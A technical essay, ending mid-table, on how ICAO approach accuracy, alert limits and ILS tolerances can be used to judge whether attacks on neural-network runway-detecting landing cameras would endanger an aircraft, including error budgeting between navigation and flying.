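# Approach navigation accuracy requirements as a measure of attacks on runway-detecting vision systems

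## Approaches, guidance errors and runway-detecting cameras

A vision-based landing system uses images from an aircraft's camera to estimate the aircraft's position relative to a runway. Most recent designs rely on a neural network, a program that learns from many labelled pictures how to find the runway in a new one. These networks can make mistakes without interference, but an attack deliberately alters the scene or the image to change the network's output. Whether the changed output endangers a landing depends on how far the aircraft strays, at what height and for how long, and on whether the crew or another instrument detects the deviation in time.

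### From 1,000 ft to touchdown

An airliner 1,000 ft above the runway, descending at the usual angle of 3°, is 5.8 km short of the aiming point, where its path meets the ground. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) places this point, a pair of painted markings, 300 m beyond the threshold, the line where the landing surface begins. At a ground speed of 140 knots, the aircraft sinks about 740 ft a minute and has a little over 80 seconds left before it reaches the aiming point.

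Throughout those seconds the pilot or autopilot needs lateral guidance, which shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the extended centreline, and vertical guidance, which shows whether it is above or below the sloping path. Errors in these directions are called cross-track and vertical errors. An along-track error, which is an error in the distance to the runway, does less harm per metre because on a 3° path a 100 m distance error shifts the correct height by only about 5 m.

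At the decision height, the crew must break off the approach unless they can see the required visual references, such as the approach lights or the runway. This height is typically 200 ft on the basic class of precision approach, and our airliner reaches it with 1.2 km and 16 seconds to go. The aircraft crosses the threshold at roughly 50 ft. A few seconds later it flares, raising its nose to slow the descent before the main wheels touch down. If anything looks wrong before touchdown, the crew can fly a go-around, adding thrust and climbing away for another attempt. The aircraft keeps sinking briefly while the engines respond, so a late decision leaves less clearance above the ground.

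Many airliners can already do all of this automatically, including the flare. Ducoffe and colleagues point out that automatic landing reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour and needs expensive installations, so operators keep it for bad weather. In clear weather, pilots still have to land by sight.

### Guidance by radio and by satellite

The instrument landing system (ILS), an international standard since 1950, guides aircraft with two sets of radio antennas. The localizer, beyond the far end of the runway, provides lateral guidance, and the glide slope antenna, beside the runway, provides vertical guidance. Each transmits two tones whose relative strength varies across the beam. The tones are equally strong on the intended path, and the receiver converts any difference between them into a needle deflection or a steering signal. The needle shows an angle, so the same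 deflection means the aircraft is fewer metres off the path as it gets closer. Buildings and uneven ground can distort the beams. *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, official guidance to pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, also warns of momentary false indications linked to a ground transmitter's signal generator.

A satellite-based approach follows a path stored in an onboard database. The receiver measures its distance from several satellites, computes its position and compares it with that path. For the more precise approaches, ground stations check the satellite signals and send corrections and warnings to the aircraft. If the receiver picks up signals from more satellites than it needs to compute a position, it can also test whether the measured distances agree, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The weak point of satellite guidance is the signal,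 which is so faint on arrival that a jammer can overpower it and a spoofer can imitate it.

A camera needs neither the beams nor the satellites, but it has to see the runway. Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, describes the goal in *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* as landing almost anywhere without needing navigation equipment at every airport. The Swiss company Daedalean built one of the best-documented systems and studied it with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) restricts that system to daylight, visibility of at least 4 km and distances between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold. The system hands over before the flare.

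### From image to position

In the Daedalean system, a forward-facing camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. One neural network looks for runways in the full image and draws a box around each. After the pilot or the flight plan has specified the target runway, a second network extracts the runway's geometry from a 128-by-128-pixel crop of the image. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation.

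Many newer designs describe that geometry by keypoints, which are image points whose real-world positions are known, usually the four corners of the runway. A calculation called Perspective-n-Point (PnP) then looks for the camera position and orientation that would place the corners as close as possible to where the network marked them. The four corners supply eight pixel coordinates, and the calculation has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The two extra coordinates give the system a limited ability to detect when the marked corners are inconsistent with each other.

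The detector in Theau and Ducoffe's *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) may propose several runways in one image, and the software passes on the proposal with the highest confidence score. A small change in the scores can therefore make the software base the whole calculation on a different object.

PnP can also magnify small errors. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against using corners alone, partly because trees can hide them and partly because the computed altitude depends on the angle between the runway's two sides, which a slightly misplaced corner changes. They instead use the point where the sidelines converge, several angles and the distance to the threshold line. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that the calculation becomes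 sensitive to small errors in the image at low altitude. Theau and Ducoffe measured the combined effect on 1,000 images with no attack. The median position error was about 70 m when they gave a standard PnP program the true corners, and about 201 m when they gave it the network's corners.

The remaining step is a filter. Positions from single images jump about, so the filter blends each new one with earlier estimates and a model of how an aircraft moves. It can give less reliable measurements less weight if it has an estimate of their uncertainty. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) extend an already trained network to provide a calibrated region of uncertainty around each corner, for use in PnP and in combining the camera with other sensors. The filtered position, or the deviation from the glide path calculated from it, goes to a cockpit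 display or an autopilot.

Most public research on the early steps uses two image collections. LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) contains 14,433 training images rendered from Google Earth and about 2,300 test images, 103 of them frames from real landings. Its labels give the pixel positions of the runway's four corners. Its main task is limited to clear daylight and scenes with only one possible landing runway, although some of the real frames show harder weather or light. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to about 110,000 images from five virtual globes and flight simulators, covering 260 airports, many with several runways. The new images cover distances from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, which on a 3° path correspond to heights from about 1,080 ft to 100 ft. This range includes nearly all of our airliner's descent but not the flare.

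The benchmark in *LARD 2.0* evaluates only the predicted box around the runway. One detector scored 0.97 out of 1 when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by half, and 0.81 when the required overlap was three quarters. These scores are useful for choosing a detector, but they do not show where the aircraft would have gone, because the runway corners and the aircraft's position are estimated in later steps. An attack study that reports only detection scores has the same limitation.

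### Adviser, cross-check or sole guide

An induced error is the change that an attack or disturbance causes in the vision system's output. The same error can be a nuisance in one aircraft and fatal in another, depending largely on how the aircraft uses that output.

When the system only advises, it shows deviations on a display and a pilot flies the aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed clear daytime weather for this use and rated failures on the usual aviation scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. They rated a missed or false runway detection as minor, because the pilot can look out of the window. They rated wrong guidance without a warning as major, because they expected the pilot to notice and correct it, but with much less margin.

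When the camera is used as a cross-check, its position estimate tests or refines a position from satellites or ILS. An attack on the camera alone then makes the two positions disagree. The aircraft might raise an alarm, or the crew might distrust the healthy sensor. If the software blends the sources, some fraction of the error caused by the attack enters the blended position. An assessor needs to know that fraction and cannot determine it from the image error alone.

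When the camera is the sole source of guidance, it steers the aircraft through the autopilot, and there is no independent source to check it against. Balduzzi and colleagues rated undetected wrong guidance in this case as catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. The camera can keep this role on the runway. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hypothetical system that uses camera images to steer along the centreline after touchdown. One version of the system includes a human who can override it, and another has no human.

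A vision system's role can change during an approach. Theau and Ducoffe describe vision as a backup for when GPS or ILS is degraded or jammed. A system that had been a cross-check may then become the sole guide, and an attacker who can jam satellite signals may be able to choose when this happens. It seems prudent to assess the system in the most demanding role that its design permits.

### Lost, mistaken or displaced

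An attack on these networks can make the system find no runway, identify the wrong surface as the runway, or find the right runway but place it slightly out of position.

When the system finds no runway, guidance stops or the filter continues from old estimates for a while. The main concerns are how long the gap lasts and whether anyone is told. A missed detection is usually the mildest effect, but Balduzzi and colleagues rated an unannounced loss of guidance in a fully autonomous aircraft as hazardous.

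Finding the wrong surface is an error of identification, and it has happened in ordinary flight tests without any attacker. On two approaches in Florida, a parallel runway came into the Daedalean camera's view first, and the system never settled on the intended one. Its uncertainty was very high and it gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway. A parallel runway may lie hundreds of metres to the side, an error that no approach could tolerate, so whether the system or the crew recognises the mistake matters more than its exact size.

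A displaced runway is harder to judge because the output looks normal. The box surrounds the correct runway and the display is steady, but the autopilot centres the aircraft on a path that has moved. The Florida tests included a mild, accidental case in which the database held a slightly wrong runway width. The system underestimated both its distance and its height, while the glide path angle stayed within 0.3° of the GPS reference. A consistency check does not necessarily help. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) show in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* that if the corners shift together as they would if the aircraft were somewhere else, the calculation gives a wrong position that is still consistent with the corners.

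Displacement also varies widely in size. An error of half a metre sideways at 1,000 ft is trivial, while one of 30 m at 50 ft could put the wheels on the grass. Detection rates and pixel errors cannot distinguish the two cases, so this effect, more than the others, needs to be measured in metres and judged against a limit based on flight requirements. Theau and Ducoffe report metres, but they count a position as safe if it lies within 1,000 m of the true position in any direction. That limit may be adequate for finding gross failures, but it is more than three times the height at which our airliner began its descent, and meeting it shows almost nothing about whether the landing would succeed.

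### The vocabulary of error

Aviation already has terms for the parts of such an error. If an aircraft is 10 m left of the position its navigation system reports, that difference is the navigation system error (NSE). If the autopilot is also holding the reported position 3 m right of the intended path, that offset is the flight technical error (FTE), which would exist even with perfect navigation. The aircraft is then 7 m left of the intended path, which is the total system error (TSE). The full definition of TSE also includes any error in the path itself, for instance when the stored coordinates of the runway are wrong. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of runway corners was usually off by a few metres.

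Induced error differs from NSE because it excludes the error the vision system had before the attack. If the system was already 4 m off to the left and the attack pushes it by 10 m, it ends up 14 m or 6 m off, depending on the direction of the push. A study that reports only the 10 m change therefore doesn't give the NSE under attack.

A 95% accuracy figure describes a navigation system's ordinary performance. It is the error that the system must stay within at least 95% of the time, and it does not limit how large the remaining errors can be. Errors caused by an attacker are not random samples from this ordinary range, so good accuracy in normal flight is weak evidence about behaviour under attack.

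Integrity concerns large errors that occur without a warning. The alert limit is the largest position error allowed without a timely warning, and the integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit without one. The aircraft cannot observe its true error, so it computes a protection level, a bound on the error that holds with a stated probability even if an assumed kind of fault goes undetected. According to Bruvik and colleagues, the crew may use the system while the protection level is below the alert limit, and the system counts as unavailable once the protection level rises above it. This guarantee depends heavily on which faults are assumed, and it does not cover an attack that corrupts more corners than the designers allowed for.

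To decide whether a reported attack would endanger a landing, an assessor therefore has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. What type of approach is the aircraft flying, and what accuracy does that approach require?
2. How much of the permitted deviation may navigation use up, and how much must remain for flying?
3. How many metres of cross-track, vertical and along-track error does the image error produce at that distance from the runway?
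4. Does the error last long enough to pass through the filter and move the aircraft?
5. Would a navigation monitor reject the false position?
6. If not, would the crew or the automation break off the approach while there is still height to do so?

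## Choosing the accuracy requirement for the type of approach

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets air navigation standards, grades approaches by how low an aircraft may descend before the crew has to see the runway. The lower that height, the smaller the permitted guidance error. ICAO wrote its error limits for radio and satellite guidance, so anyone evaluating a camera has to apply limits meant for other systems, and the choice of limit can change whether an attack counts as successful.

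### Two sets of names

Operating rules divide instrument approaches into Type A, with a minimum height of 250 ft or more, and Type B, with a lower minimum. The navigation equipment standards, which contain the accuracy figures, still use older names. A table in the Civil Aviation Authority of Nepal's *Civil Aviation Requirements for Aeronautical Telecommunication* (2019), a national version of the ICAO text, matches the two sets of names.

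| Name in the equipment standards | Name in the operating rules |
|---|---|
| Non-precision approach (no vertical guidance) | Type A, 2D |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV) | Type A, 3D |
| Category I, decision height 250 ft or more | Type A, 3D |
| Category I, decision height from 200 ft to just under 250 ft | Type B, Category I |
| Category II | Type B, Category II |
| Category III | Type B, Category III |

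Category II approaches can continue to 100 ft before the crew must see the required references. Category III approaches go lower, in some cases with no decision height. The accuracy figures are specified under the older approach names, so an assessor cannot determine which figures to use from "Type A" alone.

### The satellite figures

ICAO's satellite navigation requirements are in Annex 10, Volume I, its standard for radio navigation aids. They apply to the signal in space, meaning the combination of the satellites, any correction service and a fault-free receiver, so they limit navigation system error but not flight technical error. APV-I and APV-II are two grades of satellite approach with vertical guidance.

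| Approach | Lateral accuracy (95%) | Vertical accuracy (95%) | Lateral alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Integrity risk per approach | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APV-I | 16 m | 20 m | 40 m | 50 m | 2 in 10 million | 10 s |
| APV-II | 16 m | 8 m | 40 m | 20 m | 2 in 10 million | 6 s |
| Category I | 16 m | 6 to 4 m | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 2 in 10 million | 6 s |

ICAO calls the lateral figures "horizontal". The accuracy figures apply at the lowest height of the approach, so comparing them with an error measured 5 km from the runway may make the error seem worse than it is.

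All these numbers come from the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations*, which reproduces Amendment 85 to the Annex, dated November 2010. The authority's 2020 document of the same title reproduces Amendment 91 and contains the same accuracy, integrity and time-to-alert values.

Amendment 95, applicable since 26 November 2026, did not change the table. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026) lists the amendment's changes line by line, and they concern the definitions and wording of area navigation. Three other amendments came between 91 and 95, so anyone making a formal assessment should check the figures against the current edition.

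### What each number governs

Even at the strict end of the accuracy range, a Category I system is allowed to have a vertical error of more than 4 m up to 5% of the time. A single 5 m error is therefore allowed and is not hazardous in itself. If an attack causes 5 m errors on most approaches, the system no longer meets its accuracy requirement, but each landing may still be safe.

An alert limit applies to each individual error. Bruvik and colleagues call an error hazardous misleading information if it exceeds the limit without a timely warning. With a 10 m vertical limit, a 12 m error qualifies if no warning comes in time, but an 8 m error does not qualify even without a warning.

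Alert limits are much larger than 95% accuracy figures. *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), provides a mathematical model of satellite guidance for landing simulations. In this model, the system counts as unavailable once the standard deviation of its vertical error exceeds the 10 m alert limit divided by 5.762, or about 1.7 m. A system at that boundary would still keep 95% of its errors within about 3.4 m, so the alert limit is almost three times the 95% error of the least accurate system that a crew may use.

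Time to alert is the longest delay that ICAO permits between the start of an excessive error and the warning. Our airliner sinks about 74 ft in the 6 seconds allowed for Category I and about 123 ft in the 10 seconds allowed for APV-I.

The same ICAO table has a requirement for continuity, the probability that guidance does not drop out during the approach. For Category I, the risk of losing guidance may be at most 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. This is the figure to use for an attack that makes the runway disappear from the network's output, because it produces no position error to compare with an alert limit.

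### Ten metres or thirty-five

The range of vertical alert limits for Category I is wide enough for the error caused by a reported attack to exceed the lowest limit but stay within the highest. Guidance reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines explains where these two limits come from.

ICAO derived the 10 m limit from the ILS. It reflects how far a fault could move the glide path at a height of 200 ft, given the performance of the ILS ground monitor. The limit keeps a faulty satellite system from being worse than a faulty ILS, which means that an error of 11 m is not necessarily dangerous.

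The 35 m limit is based on obstacle clearance. An assessment assumed a constant 35 m error throughout the final approach and found that the aircraft would still clear obstacles on the approach and in a go-around. It also assumed that a barometric altimeter, independent of the satellites, would show the crew when they reached the decision height. The assessment did not cover the landing. ICAO therefore requires a safety analysis of the particular system before anyone uses a limit above 10 m.

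For the landing itself, ICAO relies mainly on the pilot, who can see the runway from the decision height onwards and correct the path. In limited trials, navigation errors below 15 m consistently led to acceptable touchdowns. Larger errors could add considerably to the crew's workload and reduce the safety margin. The worst errors brought the aircraft to its decision height too close to the runway, where the crew might try to land with an unusually high rate of descent. ICAO rates the severity of that event as major.

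One way to satisfy ICAO is to show three things about vertical error:

- it stays below 4 m at least 95% of the time;
- without a fault, it exceeds 10 m with a probability below 1 in 10 million;
- with faults included, it exceeds 15 m with a probability below 1 in 100,000.

Of the 10, 15 and 35 m figures, only 15 m is supported by evidence from landings. That evidence is limited and assumes the pilot is looking at the runway.

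### ILS tolerances in metres

ICAO specifies the ILS by the position of its beams. It sets tolerances for how closely technicians must align the average beam with the intended path, and separate tolerances for how far the beam may move before the ground monitor must shut the signal down. It gives the localizer tolerances in metres at the threshold and the glide path tolerances as fractions of the glide path angle.

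They can be converted to other heights with simple geometry. The localizer beam fans out from its antenna, so a misalignment grows in proportion to the distance from that antenna. Because the glide path angle is shallow, changing it by 7.5% moves the path up or down by about 7.5% of its height. The values below assume a 3,000 m runway with the localizer antenna 300 m beyond its far end, and a 3° path that crosses the threshold at 50 ft. The three heights are also used as decision heights: 200 ft for Category I, 100 ft for Category II and, as an example, 50 ft for Category III.

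| Tolerance | Category | At 200 ft | At 100 ft | At 50 ft (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer alignment | I | 13.3 m | 11.4 m | 10.5 m |
| | II | 5.7 m | 4.9 m | 4.5 m |
| | III | 3.8 m | 3.3 m | 3.0 m |
| Localizer monitor limit | I | 13.3 m | 11.4 m | 10.5 m |
| | II | 9.5 m | 8.2 m | 7.5 m |
| | III | 7.6 m | 6.5 m | 6.0 m |
| Glide path alignment | I and II | 4.6 m | 2.3 m | 1.1 m |
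| | III | 2.4 m | 1.2 m | 0.6 m |
| Glide path monitor limit, low / high | all | 4.6 / 6.1 m | 2.3 / 3.0 m | 1.1 / 1.5 m |

According to the Civil Aviation Authority of Nepal, a localizer may transmit outside its monitor limit for at most 10 seconds in Category I, 5 in Category II and 2 in Category III. A glide path may do so for at most 6 seconds in Category I and 2 seconds in Categories II and III. The permitted probability of false guidance from each beam is 1 in 10 million landings for Category I and 1 in 2 billion for Categories II and III. For Category I, the localizer and glide path together have a permitted probability of 2 in 10 million, the same as the satellite figure, which ICAO chose to be consistent with the ILS.

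Monitor limits serve a similar purpose to alert limits, but the two are not interchangeable because monitor limits apply to the average position of the beam. ICAO limits bends in the beam separately. At 200 ft, a Category I glide path at the upper monitor limit is 6.1 m too high, and a bend at its 95% tolerance adds 2.9 m. The total of 9 m is close to the 10 m alert limit that ICAO adopted for satellite navigation.

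The ordinary errors of the two systems also match. In EASA's model, the alignment of a Category I localizer has a standard deviation of 3.5 m at the threshold, a third of the tolerance. Combining that alignment error with the permitted bends gives a 95% error of roughly 16 m sideways at 200 ft on the runway assumed above, and the same calculation for the glide path gives a little over 4 m vertically. These are almost exactly the satellite accuracies for Category I. For the microwave landing system, a less common radio aid, the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji reproduces a permissible position error of 15 m laterally and 3.7 m vertically at 200 ft. ICAO has therefore asked for about the same accuracy from three different technologies at the same point of the approach.

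### Why the limits are tighter vertically and near the runway

An aircraft on approach has much more room beside it than below it. ICAO's path crosses the threshold at 15 m, and the standard allows for wheels that travel up to 5.8 m below the aircraft's glide path antenna. That leaves about 9 m under the wheels, so an aircraft 10 m too low would touch the ground before the runway. A vertical error also shifts the point where the path meets the ground. On a 3° path, the shift is 19 m for each metre of height, or about 190 m for a 10 m error.

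A typical airline runway is 45 m wide, which leaves a lateral margin of 22.5 m on each side of the centreline. The lateral alert limit for Category I is 40 m, so an aircraft with an undetected error just inside the limit could arrive at 200 ft lined up with the grass beside the runway. This is tolerable only because the pilot then looks out, sees that the runway is off to one side, and corrects or goes around.

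The limits shrink closer to the runway because the aircraft has less height and less time to recover. At 1,000 ft, a 20 m vertical error is 6.6% of the height, and an ILS glide path with that much error would still be within its monitor limit. At 200 ft, the same error is a third of the height and twice the strict satellite limit. Warnings also have to come faster. An aircraft at 100 ft descends to about 26 ft during a 6-second wait for a warning, but only to about 75 ft during a 2-second wait.

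Categories with lower decision heights also delay when a pilot can see the mistake. On a Category I approach, the crew takes over visually at 200 ft. On a Category III approach, the automatic system may fly all the way to the runway with little or nothing visible outside, so the guidance has to be accurate enough for landing.

### Satellite landing in Category III

Satellite guidance can support Category III landings if the airport has a ground-based augmentation system (GBAS), which uses local ground stations to correct and check the signals. According to an ICAO working paper (2025), GBAS service type C is for Category I and type D is for lower visibility, including Category III. For type D, ICAO adds technical requirements to the signal-in-space table rather than only tightening its figures.

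In EASA's simulation model, the vertical limit is 10 m for both type C and type D. The lateral limit falls from 40 m for type C to 17 m for type D, and the time to detect a fault falls from 6 seconds to 2.5. The vertical limit is more than the clearance under the wheels at the threshold, but it is only a first filter. The manufacturer must also show that the aircraft lands safely with the errors that get through.

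EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* (2022) explains this second test. For every possible size of navigation error, the manufacturer multiplies the probability that the monitor misses the error by the probability that the aircraft would then land outside a defined safe area on the runway. The result must be below 1 in 100,000. The monitor is therefore allowed to miss small errors often, because the landing will probably succeed anyway, but it must almost never miss a large one.

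Under the rule for satellite faults, for example, the monitor may miss any error below 0.75 m in the measured distance to one satellite. Above that, the permitted probability of a miss falls steeply, reaching 1 in 100,000 at 2.7 m. The resulting height error depends on where the satellites are. In EASA's example, each metre of distance error becomes 5 m of height error, so the monitor may miss any height error below 3.75 m, an 8 m error in up to about 0.7% of cases, and a 13.5 m error in up to 1 in 100,000.

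The manufacturer may not improve the result by arguing that the fault is rare, because the calculation assumes the fault is already present. EASA also requires that undetected errors, unless extremely improbable, not prevent a safe landing or go-around when all other conditions are normal.

The first of these rules suits the study of attacks. Nobody has reliable figures for how often someone will attack a landing camera, so an assessor cannot check an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million approaches in the usual way. The assessor can instead assume that an attack is under way and ask how large the error becomes, how likely the monitor is to miss it, and whether the aircraft would still land safely.

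### No regulator has set limits for cameras

As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have published accuracy limits for landing systems that use a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position from camera images. The automatic landing rule in EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* covers three sources of guidance: the ILS, the microwave landing system and GBAS.

EASA has rules for two other technologies with "vision" in their names. An enhanced flight vision system shows the pilot a sensor image of the scene ahead. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.EFVS.101 General*, the pilot must use natural vision below 100 ft unless the equipment meets stricter criteria for landing. The pilot interprets the image, so the system doesn't compute a position from it. A synthetic vision guidance system draws the terrain and runway from a database. In a comment published by EASA, the FAA said the European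 section on these systems was largely harmonised with its own guidance but too detailed for a regulation. Neither set of rules limits how far a network may misplace the corners of a runway.

EASA's work on artificial intelligence is more general. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reported that the agency's concept paper on machine learning includes visual landing guidance among its examples. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI regulations. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. If EASA sets numerical limits for landing cameras, it seems likely to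 do so in that proposal or in the technical material that follows.

In June 2026, a new issue of the concept paper extended EASA's work to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. A camera that lands an aircraft without a pilot would probably fall under this extension and outside the scope of the first proposal. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies also agreed in June to follow certification pathways and flight-deck automation through regular leadership reviews. Landing guidance does not seem to be the first candidate for approval, since Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun alerting and then traffic detection as the likely first applications.

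### Borrowing limits from other systems

Researchers have started to apply the existing approach categories to vision-based navigation. A study in Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* uses Category I as the eventual target for a system that combines cameras, inertial sensors and satellite navigation. *PASS* (2026) presents a simulator for developing Category III integrity methods for cameras and inertial sensors, on the grounds that accuracy alone is not enough for safety-critical navigation.

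The best reason to apply existing navigation limits to vision systems is that the limits depend mostly on the aircraft and the airport. Obstacle heights and runway widths are the same whichever sensor provides the guidance. ICAO carried its ILS requirements over to satellite navigation, although the two systems have different kinds of error. Without a common limit, each study can choose its own, and the results can't be compared directly.

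An assessor can use the 10 m limit without the statistics that satellite engineers use to show compliance. According to the study in Inside GNSS, methods for checking the integrity of satellite navigation are generally a poor fit for vision, and few statistical models exist for how vision measurements fail. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to prove that a camera meets an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million, but it matters less for deciding how large an error an aircraft can tolerate.

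How quickly the errors change is a more awkward difference. EASA warns that a demonstration with one means of navigation may not be valid for another. In its model for type C satellite guidance, errors drift with a natural period of about ten minutes, so they hardly change during the last minute of an approach, and the aircraft settles onto a slightly displaced path. A camera's error can change from one image to the next, and the autopilot may start steering back and forth in response. Two errors with the same 10 m peak can therefore move the aircraft differently.

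Some limits also depend on protections that a camera system may lack. The 35 m vertical limit depends on a separate altimeter and a pilot who will look out at the decision height, so it is not justified if the camera also supplies the height or no pilot is watching. In clear weather, however, limits written for flight in cloud may be stricter than necessary, because a pilot who has had the runway in sight since 1,000 ft can notice an error long before 200 ft.

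On balance, it is reasonable to borrow a navigation accuracy limit if the conditions behind it also hold for the camera. For errors measured far from the runway, the ILS tolerances are usually the better comparison because they widen with distance, as camera errors tend to do. At the decision height, the satellite navigation limits are easier to use.

### A limit for each role

For a camera that only advises a pilot in clear weather, the APV limits (40 m laterally, and 50 or 20 m vertically depending on the grade of approach) are a sensible choice down to 250 ft. If the pilot continues to follow the display below that height, the Category I limits are more appropriate. The standard vertical limit is then 10 m, and ICAO's trials no longer support a normal landing beyond 15 m. The Daedalean system operates to 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, where a 3° path is about 145 ft high. That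 is below the lowest Category I decision height, so the Category I limits do not cover the last part of its operation.

A camera that cross-checks another sensor should meet the limit for the approach the aircraft is flying. The assessor should apply that limit to the blended position that the aircraft follows. If the camera can only raise an alarm, the assessor should use the continuity requirement.

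When the camera is the only source of guidance until a pilot takes over at 200 ft, the Category I limits apply, and the vertical limit should be 10 m. A vertical limit of 35 m would need its own safety analysis, which an attack study is unlikely to contain. The 40 m lateral limit is acceptable if the pilot can see the runway in time. If there is any doubt about that, the ILS monitor limit of about 13 m at the same height is safer.

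The Category III limits apply to a camera that guides the aircraft to touchdown. An undetected error of more than 17 m laterally or 10 m vertically should count as a failure. An error of less than 6 m laterally and about 1 m vertically at the threshold is no larger than the beam shift that a Category III ILS monitor allows. Errors between these limits need a landing simulation, because the outcome depends on the aircraft and on how the error develops.

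If the camera also guides the aircraft after touchdown, the relevant limits apply to the aircraft's actual path along the runway. For automatic steering on the ground, EASA requires the midpoint between the main wheels to stay within 8.2 m of the centreline in more than 95% of landings. That 8.2 m includes steering errors as well as navigation errors, so the limit on the camera's error must be smaller.

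## Dividing the permitted deviation between navigation and flying

Ordinary navigation and flying errors use up part of the permitted deviation, so an attack can add only what remains before the total exceeds the published limit. The remainder is often much smaller than the limit itself.

### Adding the errors

At any given moment the errors add up, with left and right, or high and low, counted as opposite signs:

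TSE = NSE + FTE + path-definition error

The last term covers errors in the path itself. In *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility*, García Crespillo, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note that engineers normally neglect this term, though neglecting it is less safe when a camera relies on an open database of runway corners.

Engineers also need to describe thousands of approaches, on which the errors vary. If the errors are independent of each other and average zero, their variances add:

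σ²(TSE) = σ²(NSE) + σ²(FTE) + σ²(path definition)

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely an error spreads around its average, and the formula is called the root-sum-square rule. If the errors also follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the same rule works for 95% figures, because each is 1.96 standard deviations. A navigation error of 16 m and a flying error of 12 m combine to 20 m rather than 28 m, because large errors in the same direction seldom coincide.

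The root-sum-square rule allows a larger navigation error than simple subtraction would. If the total deviation may reach 20 m and flying needs 12 m, subtraction would leave 8 m for navigation, but the root-sum-square rule leaves 16 m.

### Why a constant error needs direct addition

Suppose an attack shifts the vision system's output 10 m to one side for the whole approach. Combining that 10 m with the 20 m total by the root-sum-square rule gives 22.4 m, but the correct 95% figure is about 26.8 m.

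The rule fails for a constant error because it relies on errors partly cancelling. A constant 10 m error shifts the centre of the random errors 10 m from the intended path without changing their spread. The autopilot doesn't correct this shift because it follows the displaced path, and the deviation display shows only the flying error.

The probability of exceeding a permitted deviation L on either side is then:

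P = Q((L − E) / σ) + Q((L + E) / σ)

E is the constant error, σ is the standard deviation of TSE without the attack, and Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than z standard deviations. The second term is usually negligible because it covers the side the aircraft has moved away from.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* treats satellite faults the same way. A manufacturer adds a constant bias to the fault-free distributions of NSE and FTE and repeats the calculation for every relevant size of bias. The FAA allows manufacturers to treat the fault as constant throughout the approach and landing because it considers this the worst case. A camera error that changes from image to image needs separate treatment.

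Each aircraft has to land with its own error, even if attacks push different aircraft in different directions and the errors average zero across a fleet. An attacker can also choose the more harmful direction.

The system's ordinary NSE can also easily be counted twice. If a study reports the induced error, that figure is E, and the ordinary NSE belongs in σ. If it reports the total position error under attack, that figure already includes the ordinary NSE, and only the flying and path-definition errors remain to be added.

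### How closely pilots and autopilots follow the path

FTE depends on who or what is flying. In *Analysis of Flight Technical Error on Straight, Final Approach Segments*, Levy, Som and Greenhaw list the autopilot mode, the navigation mode, turns and speed changes among the factors that affect position error. The most useful public figures are the limits that regulators set for certification, expressed in microamps (µA) of the current that drives the ILS needle. Full-scale deflection is 150 µA, so one dot on a two-dot display is 75 µA.

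For Category II, EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) apply the same limits to automatic approaches and to those a pilot flies by hand using a flight director, which displays steering commands. Test crews record the largest deviation as the aircraft descends from 300 to 100 ft on each of at least 30 approaches. The results must show, with 90% confidence, that this maximum stays within the limits on 95% of approaches. At least three pilots must share the hand-flown tests. The FAA requires aircraft to stay within its limits for 95% of the time instead of on 95% of approaches.

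Area navigation, in which the aircraft follows a computed path, allows much more deviation. The UK CAA's *AMC4 SPO.OP.116 Performance-based navigation* normally limits cross-track deviation to half the navigation value of the procedure, with brief excursions up to the full value. By contrast, García Crespillo and colleagues assume a flying error of only 0.5 m for air taxis.

The metre values below use EASA's model of the ILS beams, a 3° path and the same 3,000 m runway as the earlier ILS figures.

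| How the aircraft is flown | Lateral limit | Vertical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot or flight director, Category II (EASA) | 25 µA: 23 m at 200 ft, 19 m at 100 ft | 75 µA: 7.3 m at 200 ft, 3.7 m at 100 ft |
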